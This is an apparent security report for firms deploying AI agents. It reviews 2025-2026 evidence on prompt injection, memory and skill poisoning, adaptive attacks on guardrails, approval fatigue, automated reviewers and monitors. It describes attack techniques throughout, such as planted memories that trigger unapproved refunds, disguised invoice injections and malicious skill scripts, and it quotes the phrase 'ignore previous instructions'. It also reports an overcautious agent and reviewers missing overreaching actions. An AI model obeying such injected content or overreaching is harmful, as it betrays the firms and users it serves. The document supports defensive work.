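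When concealment was required, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates for Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were 1.0% and 1.3%. Across all the models, the correlation between general ability and robustness was weak and could have been due to chance. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but the success rate against Kimi K2 was only 4.8%. A model's family and training seemed to matter more than its general ability.

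Success rates also varied with the type of work. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts in tool-use scenarios, 3.1% in graphical interfaces and 2.5% in coding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was weaker in graphical interfaces, where its rate was 16.2%, nearly double its rate with tools. Opus 4.5 was also weaker there, at 1.1% against 0.6%. A firm therefore can't assume that a rate measured on a coding agent applies to an agent that clicks through a supplier's website.

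Participants had advantages that a stranger emailing the bookkeeper would lack. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew the exact tool call they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. However, the rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. An expert with the same information would presumably succeed more often than the average, so the bound is too low for skilled attackers.

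Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. A later comparison used attacks that had already succeeded at least once. They succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it, a modest difference measured in a single model.

### Attacks that work on many models

That comparison came from a rerun of 2,679 successful attacks against every model in the contest and two others. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A firm that finds an attack that works on a strong model therefore cannot rely on switching suppliers to escape it.

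Some attacks needed hardly any adaptation. One participant used a single template, which presents the task as a simulation with its own control panel, to produce 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios and nine models. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a similar pattern among 1,433 winning attacks in another 2026 contest, which the company ran with researchers at UC Berkeley. A fake approval from a vice-president can get a claim past an expenses agent, and much the same trick can inflate an order placed by a supply agent. Testing an invoice agent only with invoice fraud would miss attacks developed on unrelated products.

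In 2025, Gray Swan ran a larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute, in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the results, one of the organisers reports about 60,000 policy violations, with at least one against every agent. That is roughly 3% of attempts, as in 2026, but the similarity means little because the models differed and the 2025 contest did not require concealment.

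The organisers hoped to repeat the newer contest every quarter, but Gray Swan's *Latest News* page lists no results from a further round between March and mid-August 2026.

### What the newer system cards report

Newer models have replaced all the Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the March results. Anthropic, for example, has gone from Opus 4.5 through several generations to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The contest is still useful for its method and its evidence on how attacks spread, but its ranking is not a reliable guide for a firm choosing a model today.

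Developers report their own tests of newer models in the system cards that accompany each release. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is unusually informative because it separates results by type of work and number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks in a restricted coding environment failed every time over 200 attempts. In a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. These figures are for the model without extra safeguards, and Opus 4.6 is now several generations old.

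Later cards report improvements. In June, Anthropic found Sonnet 5 more robust to injection than Sonnet 4.6. It also reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result to date on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives the success rates of adaptive attacks, which attackers revise in response to the defence they face. In coding, the rate was 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts at each scenario. The fivefold fall is more informative than either figure, because the level of protection each figure implies depends heavily on whether it is a percentage of attempts or of scenarios.

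In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, again without the safeguards used in production. But as a coding or computer-use agent, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared. Resisting instructions hidden in a supplier's email is evidently a different skill from refusing a harmful request that the user types, and a firm that lets many people message one agent needs to know how well the model does both.

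Developers choose the tests in their own cards, so a firm should compare a new model with its predecessor on the same test and be wary of comparisons between companies. The trend at Anthropic is still clear, and it makes old attack rates a poor guide to current ones.

### From one attempt to many

A rate of 0.5% per attempt sounds low. Whether it is low depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

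1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.5%, this gives about 39% over 100 attempts and 92% over 500. An agent that reads a few hundred outside emails a day could quickly face 500 attempts if an attacker automated the sending.

The Opus 4.6 results show that real attempts are not independent. Given a 17.8% success rate for one attempt, the formula predicts that the attacker's success rate would pass 78.6% at the eighth attempt, but in the test it took 200 attempts to reach that rate. Some tasks were probably easy to attack and others very hard, so repeated attempts kept failing on the same hard tasks.

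An average hides this kind of variation. If an attack works in 0.5% of attempts on every task, 500 attempts on any one task have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attack instead works every time on one task in 200 and never on the rest, the average is still 0.5%, but 500 attempts on a task picked at random have only a 0.5% chance of succeeding. Any variation between tasks lowers the chance of success in this way, because the chance that all *n* attempts fail, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is a convex function of the success rate *p*, so its average over unequal tasks is higher than its value at the average rate.

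The contest shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, and 37 scenarios counted towards the final results. If they had spread these attempts evenly, each scenario would have received about 324, and the formula would predict at least one success in about 30 scenarios. They succeeded in 13. Some of the gap may come from participants concentrating on the scenarios they found easiest. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

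Attackers also learn, which makes the formula wrong in the other direction. In the contest, successes against several models began to accumulate faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, probably because participants had found a strategy that worked and were reusing it. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but a template with a few words changed still counted as a new attempt. When they reran attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models on those same models, at least half worked again.

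If an agent is built on a model that anyone can rent, an attacker could make the first few hundred attempts on a private copy of the same product and send the firm only the email that worked. The firm would then see one attempt, and its chance of success could be much closer to 50% than to 0.5%. Differences in the firm's tools and instructions would lower that chance by an unknown amount. Agents that share a model can also all fail on the same day, so a firm with 40 of them should not treat their risks as independent.

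A result of zero also needs careful interpretation, because 200 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time if the true success rate were 1.5%. Firms should ask vendors for a curve of successes against attempts for each type of task, which would be more informative than any single rate.

A firm's expected harm in a year is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the average loss from a success. Contests estimate only the chance of success, so even a perfect curve would leave out the other two numbers. Prize money determined how many people attacked and how hard they tried, so the 272,000 attempts don't measure how often criminals write to accounts departments. The tools were simulated, so there were no real losses to measure. Whatever the success rate, the firm can at least use its own controls to cap the loss, as with the invoice agent's limit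 of £20,000 a day.

### OpenClaw and five variants

Contests test a model in an environment that the organisers build, whereas a firm buys or installs a product in which a vendor has already chosen the tools, the defaults and often the model. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (April 2026), Wang, Gao and colleagues tested OpenClaw and five commercial versions of it with 205 cases each. The five versions were AutoClaw (Zhipu AI), QClaw (Tencent), KimiClaw (Moonshot AI), MaxClaw (MiniMax) and ArkClaw (Volcano Engine).

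The test cases fall into 13 categories that follow the usual stages of a break-in, from reconnaissance and initial access, through stealing credentials and moving to other machines, to data theft and destruction. A case counts as a success if the agent carried out the harmful step, so the rates here are shares of test cases.

Overall, the rates ran from 16% for MaxClaw to 55% for QClaw. OpenClaw's rate was 19%, and four of its five variants did worse. The researchers did not hold the model constant, so these results don't show that vendors made OpenClaw less safe by packaging it. OpenClaw ran on GPT-5.4 mini, QClaw on Claude Sonnet 4, AutoClaw on GLM-4.6V and KimiClaw on Kimi-K2.5.

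The researchers also ran OpenClaw on Kimi-K2.5, the model KimiClaw uses, so these two products can be compared fairly. Attacks succeeded in 50 of 205 cases (24%) on OpenClaw and 84 of 205 (41%) on KimiClaw. Changing OpenClaw's model from GPT-5.4 mini to Kimi-K2.5 raised its rate by only about five percentage points, so in this one pair the packaging made more difference than the model. The researchers attribute KimiClaw's higher rate to its deeper use of tools and more permissive behaviour while running. For the other four variants, the evidence does not separate the vendor's contribution from the model's.

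The category results for KimiClaw and OpenClaw on the same model are more mixed than the totals. KimiClaw moved to other machines in 8 of 12 cases, compared with 1 of 12 for OpenClaw, and ran malicious code in 6 of 12, compared with none. However, KimiClaw sent no data out in 15 attempts, while OpenClaw sent data out in three. KimiClaw's web interface also has a blocklist that rejects messages containing sensitive terms. This control is enforced but weak, because an attacker can rephrase the request.

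There is a more basic problem with the totals. Many cases are direct commands that an administrator might give on any working day, such as listing the network interfaces or the running processes. An agent that obeys its owner's request to list them has arguably done its job. Reconnaissance and discovery, the two categories where such commands are most common, account for 43 of the 205 cases but 26 of OpenClaw's 40 successes on GPT-5.4 mini. Leaving them out changes the rates considerably:

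| Product | All 205 cases | Without reconnaissance and discovery (162 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | 16% | 7% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | 19% | 9% |
| OpenClaw, Kimi-K2.5 | 24% | 15% |
| ArkClaw | 30% | 20% |
| KimiClaw, Kimi-K2.5 | 41% | 31% |
| AutoClaw, GLM-4.6V | 50% | 41% |
| QClaw, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 46% |

The order stays the same, which suggests that harmless commands do not explain the differences between products. KimiClaw's rate is now about double OpenClaw's on the same model. The researchers appear to have run each case about once, though, so results for a single category, which often has 10 to 15 cases, are rough.

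These numbers matter more when people other than the owner can give the agent instructions. An owner who asks for a list of passwords is entitled to one, but in the shared Slack channel the same request could come from the contractor. In that setting, the tests measure how often the model's own caution would stop a colleague from misusing the agent. That caution failed in some of the test cases for every product.

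The researchers also report that requests using indirect file paths could reach files outside OpenClaw's workspace, the directory its file tools are supposed to stay within. In its replies, OpenClaw printed a private key and access tokens in full. A more careful model would help keep secrets out of replies, but the workspace limit is supposed to work regardless of what the model does, so a firm would need to fix it in code or run the agent in a properly isolated sandbox.

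### Poisoned memory, identity files and skills

The attacks described so far finish within one session. But OpenClaw loads certain files at the start of every session, so an attacker who changes one of them can influence later sessions. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, using a live OpenClaw installation with real connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. They used their own accounts and kept Stripe in test mode, so no money moved.

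The researchers sorted the agent's files into three groups. Knowledge is its long-term memory, identity covers the files that describe its personality, owner and operating rules, and capability is its skills, including any scripts they contain. In each attack, the researchers first planted something in one of these groups, then sent an ordinary-looking request to trigger it, usually in a new session.

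For example, they had the agent record in its memory that the owner regularly issues a batch of refunds. When later asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded recent customers without asking for confirmation. Without the false memory, it had treated batch refunds as a significant step and asked first. In another case they listed their own address as a backup location in the owner's profile. When somebody asked the agent to back up its settings, it sent its credentials there. The model could still recognise credentials as sensitive, but the profile made the destination look approved.

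There were 12 harmful outcomes, including leaked medical records, cancelled subscriptions and deleted mail. The researchers tested each outcome without poisoning and with several kinds of poisoning, for a total of 88 cases per model, and averaged the results over five runs. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation, and they checked the outcome outside the agent, for instance by looking for the email at its destination. The table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded:

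| Files poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Poisoning one group of files raised the average success rate from about 25% to between 64% and 74%. Even without poisoning, a plain harmful request worked between 10% and 37% of the time, which is also worrying. The developers have since released newer models, and better resistance to injection may have lowered some of these figures. The problem probably remains, because the files are meant to influence the agent, and a false entry about refunds looks much like a true one.

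These rates are far higher than those in the public contest, but they measure different things. The contest rates are averages over hundreds of thousands of attempts by people who had to find an attack that worked. In this experiment, security researchers with experience of OpenClaw wrote each attack by hand. They sent their prompts over Telegram, the kind of channel an owner uses, and installed the harmful skills themselves. A stranger would first have to get a message to the agent or persuade somebody to install a skill. Installing a malicious skill is a realistic risk, since researchers have found many in public marketplaces, but the experiment did not measure how often either route works.

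Wang and colleagues also measured the two phases separately and found that planting a false memory was the easier one. The models accepted between 87.5% and 100% of attempts to add to the agent's knowledge, and between 65% and 96% of attempts to change its identity files. An assistant that is meant to learn cannot refuse all such changes. When the researchers told the agent to protect these files, it rejected legitimate updates almost as often as malicious ones.

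For skills, the result depended heavily on where the attacker put the harmful part. Opus 4.6 followed harmful instructions in the skill's description in only 3% of cases but ran harmful scripts in every case. The model reads the description before using a skill but generally runs the script without reading it. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the script and refused, so it ran harmful scripts in 77% of cases.

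One of those scripts looked up an internet address, as described, while deleting the agent's entire workspace in the background. Even a model that resists injection perfectly would have run it. Reviewing skills before installation might catch such a script. A sandbox would confine the damage, but even a well-configured one would probably have allowed this deletion, because the agent needs to write to its own workspace. The firm would then have to restore the files from a backup that the agent cannot change or delete.

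## Experiments that test guardrails, approvals and monitors

Attack contests mostly test models on their own, but a firm would put safeguards around the model, such as a classifier that screens incoming mail, a policy that restricts the agent's tools, or a person who approves payments. Researchers have tested all of these, and the results depend heavily on whether the attacker could adapt the attack to the safeguard.

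### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

Developers build an injection classifier by training a small language model to tell known injections from harmless texts. It may learn to pick out phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", or any message addressed to an AI assistant. The developers then test it on a benchmark, often a fixed list of injections that predates the classifier and uses much the same phrases. A perfect score on this static test means that the classifier recognises a familiar style of attack, but an attacker whose first email fails can write the next one in another style.

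An adaptive test gives the attacker that second email, and the hundredth. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran such tests on twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against users who try to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who knows how the defence works. Every attack used the same loop of proposing an injection, scoring the result and revising what worked. The injections came from four sources:

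- gradient methods, which use the model's internal calculations to adjust the text
- reinforcement learning, which trains another model to write injections
- search, in which a language model rewrites the best injections so far
- an online contest with more than 500 participants

The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of them. Spotlighting marks off outside text with delimiters, much like OpenClaw's untrusted-content labels. In AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks on it rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. It exceeded 90% against three classifiers and reached 71% against a fourth, PIGuard.

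One injection that got past a classifier was worded like an office notice about a new company policy, under which staff must log calendar changes by deleting a certain file. A classifier strict enough to catch this would also flag many real notices. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem, though Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers.

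Automated attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

### Adaptive attacks on a small budget

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with knowledge and computing power that few criminals have. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes much less of both. Its attacker does not know which defence is in place or what the user asked for, and learns only how many attempts succeeded. Six times for each target, a language model looks at the scores of earlier injections, works out what might be going wrong and writes a new one.

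Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. Some defences add labels or reminders to the prompt, and others filter what the agent reads. The rest, which they call system-level defences, constrain what the agent does. Among the filters, PIGuard deletes sentences that its classifier flags, and DataFilter is a language model that rewrites each tool's output to remove injections. Among the system-level defences, Progent checks tool calls against a policy, while ROPE and CaMeL track where the arguments came from. The table gives results for an agent built on GPT-4o mini, using 389 attack cases and 57 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo:

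| Defence | Static attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 52% | 67% |
| Spotlighting | 52% | 47% | 60% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 28% | 44% |
| DataFilter | 13% | 33% | 65% |
| Progent | 8% | 8% | 63% |
| ROPE | 6% | 4% | 60% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 26% |

PIGuard and CaMeL both had perfect scores against the static attack, but their scores differed against the adaptive one. Some success rates are lower for the adaptive attack than for the static attack because the attacker's program was not allowed to reuse the static text. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better.

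In a static attack on a bill, the inserted text was a tagged message that greeted the AI assistant and asked for a transfer, and PIGuard deleted most of it. The adaptive version looked like a bill. It listed a small fee, gave the attacker's account as the payee and said that the payment destination had changed. PIGuard passed it unaltered, and the agent paid. A payment system that compares bank details with those on file would have refused the transfer without having to recognise an attack.

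Filters add less protection to models that already resist prompt injection. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no defence, adaptive attacks succeeded in 1.8% of cases. Adding the PIGuard filter reduced this to 0.8%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70% to 47%.

Vague requests are the hardest to protect. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 17% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details. The rate was 54% when the user had left the action itself to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list", though that figure comes from only 24 cases. With such a request, the attacker doesn't need to write anything that looks like an instruction to a machine, because the user has already asked the agent to follow whatever the list contains.

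*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) excludes such requests from its scope. For other requests, the defence reruns each step with the influence of outside text weakened. If the proposed tool call disappears, AttriGuard blocks it, because the outside text probably caused it. No static attack succeeded, and adaptive attacks succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82% for other defences that had done well on static tests. AttriGuard tests the action instead of the wording, but it is still an advisory check because it depends on how a model behaves.

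### Progent's tool policies

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a checker between the agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and the checker blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the policy for each task. In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email:

1. Before the agent opens any mail, the policy-writing model reads the request and allows a single call, a search for that email.
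2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the account and posting to Slack. A solver finds that the new policy allows more than the old one, so the change needs approval.
3. Once the agent has found the account name, the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that account. The solver finds that this only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
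4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. This may fool the model into proposing a rule for sending mail, but the solver flags the expansion. If the approver refuses, the checker blocks the call.

Shi and colleagues prove that the agent's permissions can't grow without approval, but the proof does not cover how well the approver decides. In the main experiment, which used GPT-4o, they simulated a user who approves everything, and the attack success rate on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

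But when every expansion was approved, that result depended partly on the policy-writing model resisting the injections, which is an advisory check. The 2.5% rate, measured with the initial policy fixed, is safer to rely on because the attacker's text had no influence on that policy. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

Those attacks were static, but the developers also tried adaptive attacks on the model that updates the policy, again with a user who approves everything. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) cite success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% from that test in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They then repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both agent and policy writer. Their adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as a routine, already authorised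 step.

| | No defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45% | 27% | 26% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the static one, perhaps because its polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey it. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one hand-written template, on eight user tasks in each of three suites, so the result is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. In one suite, no attack succeeded even without a defence. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

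The AutoDojo results support the claim that rewording an injection does little against Progent. Ma and colleagues also found that Progent greatly reduced the share of tasks agents completed on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The share fell from 47% to 7% with GPT-4o mini and from 37% to 2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Progent's low attack rate on AgentDyn is therefore weak evidence of its security, because an agent that can do almost nothing is hard to misuse.

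### An output filter that leaked nothing

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) placed three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had another language model try to extract them. The attacking model sent ten messages a round and revised them based on the replies. The researchers tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, in more than 20,000 attacks.

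All five single defences that relied wholly or partly on a model's judgement eventually suffered a critical leak, roughly equivalent to losing all three secrets. The quickest failed after 39 rounds and the slowest after 277. An output filter, ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

The test was much narrower than an agent's job. The filter had a list of the exact strings to look for, and the researchers counted leaks by searching for the same strings. If the chatbot had spelled a secret backwards, the leak might have passed the filter and gone uncounted. No such list exists for an invoice agent, because a competitor's price can be confidential in one email and harmless in another. The agent can also do damage without revealing anything, by paying the wrong account. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells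 tools for verifying such defences, and the paper recommends them.

Reliance on the model doesn't fully explain which defences failed. A configuration that combined all the defences except the output filter leaked fragments in 23 of 5,000 attacks but never a full secret. And the defence that broke first, after 39 rounds, screened incoming messages partly with fixed rules in code. Moving a check into code evidently isn't enough if the people writing the rules have to guess what an attacker might write. The output filter worked because it checked for something exact. A firm can filter outgoing messages for its passwords and access keys in the same way, because these are known strings that should never appear there.

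### Approval by people

*Trident*'s tests assumed an ideal user who rejects every harmful request, but real users approve nearly all requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

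Most commands are harmless, so an approval rate doesn't measure how often people approve dangerous ones. To find out, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what was being tested. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

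The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting a real database might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automated reviewer. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because almost all are harmless.

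The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Of the 116 it allowed, the testers had refused six, or about 5%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16. A firm therefore can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often a dangerous command would get past both.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that users read the plans. For the invoice agent, this favours a few approval requests about contracts or new payees over a prompt for every tool call. Progent's solver helps limit these requests, because only 6% of policy updates in its AgentDojo tests needed approval.

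### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's reviewer is a language model that judges proposed actions in place of the user. The harness enforces each verdict, but the judgement is advisory. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and it withholds tool outputs because they may contain injections. File reads and in-project edits bypass the reviewer.

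A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a second stage reasons about what the first has blocked. Anthropic's tests, published in March 2026, show what the second stage gains and loses:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

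The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday use, but it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic says the reviewer should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

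An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, produced much worse results using 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old branches without saying exactly which. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 81% of the actions that went too far and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the reviewer, but the reviewer also missed 70% of the harmful actions that did.

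The gap between 17% and 81% probably comes mostly from differences in the requests. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4127, a reviewer that can't read tool outputs can't check whose job that was. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about its surroundings. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), a later study of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the same benchmark, states its main finding in its title. Firms can apply this with little effort by having users name the jobs, files or suppliers that a task covers.

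Anthropic has also tested the reviewer on synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

In a separate injection test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on. This is weaker evidence for the reviewer than it seems, because the attacks were a fixed set optimised against an older Claude model and were not adapted to the reviewer. The average success rate was also only 0.09% with the safeguards off, so there was almost nothing for the reviewer to stop.

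### Monitors

A monitor reads the record of what an agent has done, and sometimes its written reasoning, and raises an alarm if it detects a problem. Many monitors are language models that make the same kinds of mistake as a reviewer, but they often check an action only after it is complete. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's report on how well oversight will work as AI systems become more capable and what could weaken it.

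A month with few alarms is hard to interpret unless the firm knows how much its monitor misses. Suppose a monitor finds ten overreaching actions. The true number is probably about 12 if the monitor misses 17% of such actions, but over 50 if it misses 81%. For this reason, AISI treats the counts from its monitor, which looks for models cheating in tests, as lower bounds. A firm can estimate its monitor's miss rate by planting harmful actions in the logs and counting the alarms, though planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones.

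### Finished work and false alarms

A guardrail that deletes text can remove a sentence the agent needs, and the task then fails without anyone seeing an alarm. Anthropic's injection scanner avoids this by leaving the text in place and adding a warning. This disrupts less useful work, but the protection depends on the agent heeding the warning.

Training a model to resist prompt injection can make it too cautious. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that needed a verification code to change a password. After such training, the agent asked the user for the code, although it could have looked the code up and had instructions to finish the task alone. Their method reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered success on ordinary tasks by one percentage point, compared with seven for an earlier method. However, they tested it only on static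 attacks, and MetaSecAlign had a similarly low attack success rate of 2% before anyone adapted attacks to it.

Tool policies and origin tracking give the strongest protection against reworded injections, as the seL4 and CaMeL experiments also suggest, but their drawbacks are greatest when nobody can predict the task. According to He and colleagues, CaMeL also used about five times as many tokens (the units of text for which providers charge) as an undefended agent. Paying invoices is predictable enough for a tight policy, but handling whatever arrives in a director's inbox probably isn't, so the firm would have to restrict that assistant's access instead.

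When agents rarely overreach, even a reviewer with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless actions than bad ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 overreaches and the reviewer has Anthropic's published error rates. In 100,000 actions, it would stop 83 of the 100 bad ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. Its first stage alone would stop 93 bad actions and nearly 8,500 harmless ones. These mistakes are tolerable in Claude Code because a blocked agent usually tries another approach, and the software prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If a firm sent every block to its security team, the team would soon start approving actions without reading them, as other approvers do.

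No single guardrail protects well, lets the agent finish its work and raises few false alarms. For the invoice agent, a sensible order is to enforce limits on payees, amounts and credentials in code, use an automated reviewer for actions the rules can't settle, and save human approval for new commitments. The firm can add a classifier if it causes few tasks to fail, but shouldn't relax an enforced limit because of it.

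### Staff who go around the controls

A common objection to strict controls is that they drive employees to unmanaged tools, where the firm has no controls at all. Some users do try to avoid controls. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off approval requests or stopped them for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted the automated reviewer because constant requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. This evidence concerns people loosening controls on a tool they already use, and doesn't measure how many would move to a different one.

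The figures are evidence against constant interruption, not against every strict control. An employee never notices a credential broker, and notices a £2,000 payment limit only when a payment exceeds it. Replacing repeated approval requests with such limits can make an agent safer and less annoying. The objection is stronger against a filter or policy that leaves a third of the work unfinished, because staff then have a good reason to look for an alternative.

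Before the rollout, a firm can run the controls on a sample of real tasks and count how many legitimate ones fail. During use, somebody needs the authority to widen a permission within hours, since an employee with a deadline won't wait two weeks. Some people will still connect their work mailbox to an agent at home, so the firm also has to restrict which outside applications can connect to its accounts. Loosening the managed agent until it is equally exposed would not protect the firm from that risk.

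## Penetration tests, internet scans and surveys of agents in use

In most experiments so far, researchers set up the agent themselves. Evidence about products in real use comes from penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), internet scans and surveys. This evidence is patchier than that from the experiments, and much of it comes from companies that sell security products.

### IBM's tests of two proprietary products

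*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM team's 2025 attacks on two proprietary agent products, which the paper does not name. The attacks tested whether an agent built by a company, with coding standards and a security review before release, is sounder than a free project such as OpenClaw, as a buyer might expect.

The first was a coding assistant for GitHub, where people report bugs by opening an "issue", a post that others can comment on. When a developer adds a special tag to the issue, the assistant copies the project's code to its own server, locates the fault and posts a suggested fix. If editing is enabled, it also writes the code change for a developer to review.

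The threat model had two kinds of attacker, contributors and owners. A contributor can read the code and open issues but cannot change the code, and must wait for an owner to apply the tag. An owner can also add files to a repository and might use them to attack the assistant's servers. Either might want to corrupt a project they cannot edit, steal private code, or run programs on the machines that host the assistant. Both see only what the assistant posts or visibly does. The testers had the source code, which saved them time, but they think a determined outsider could have inferred much of the same information.

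The contributor's position was enough to mount an attack. The assistant compared the error messages in an issue with the code, but when the two disagreed it often relied on the issue. A stranger could therefore report a fault that did not exist and steer the assistant towards a harmful "fix". Attackers could also test attacks on their own projects, because the assistant was open to the public and posted detailed comments even when an injection failed.

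An attacker could also use an issue to make the assistant run commands on its server. The testers used this to connect the server to a machine they controlled, and found that they could reach cloud storage holding copies of other repositories that used the assistant. So a person who could only file a bug report might, once an owner had tagged it, access the code of unrelated projects.

The second product was a platform on which users build chatbot agents from ready-made tools and publish them. The attacker was an ordinary user with a legitimate account. The testers asked whether such a user could break out of an agent into the underlying platform, and set aside the trivial case of someone publishing a malicious agent.

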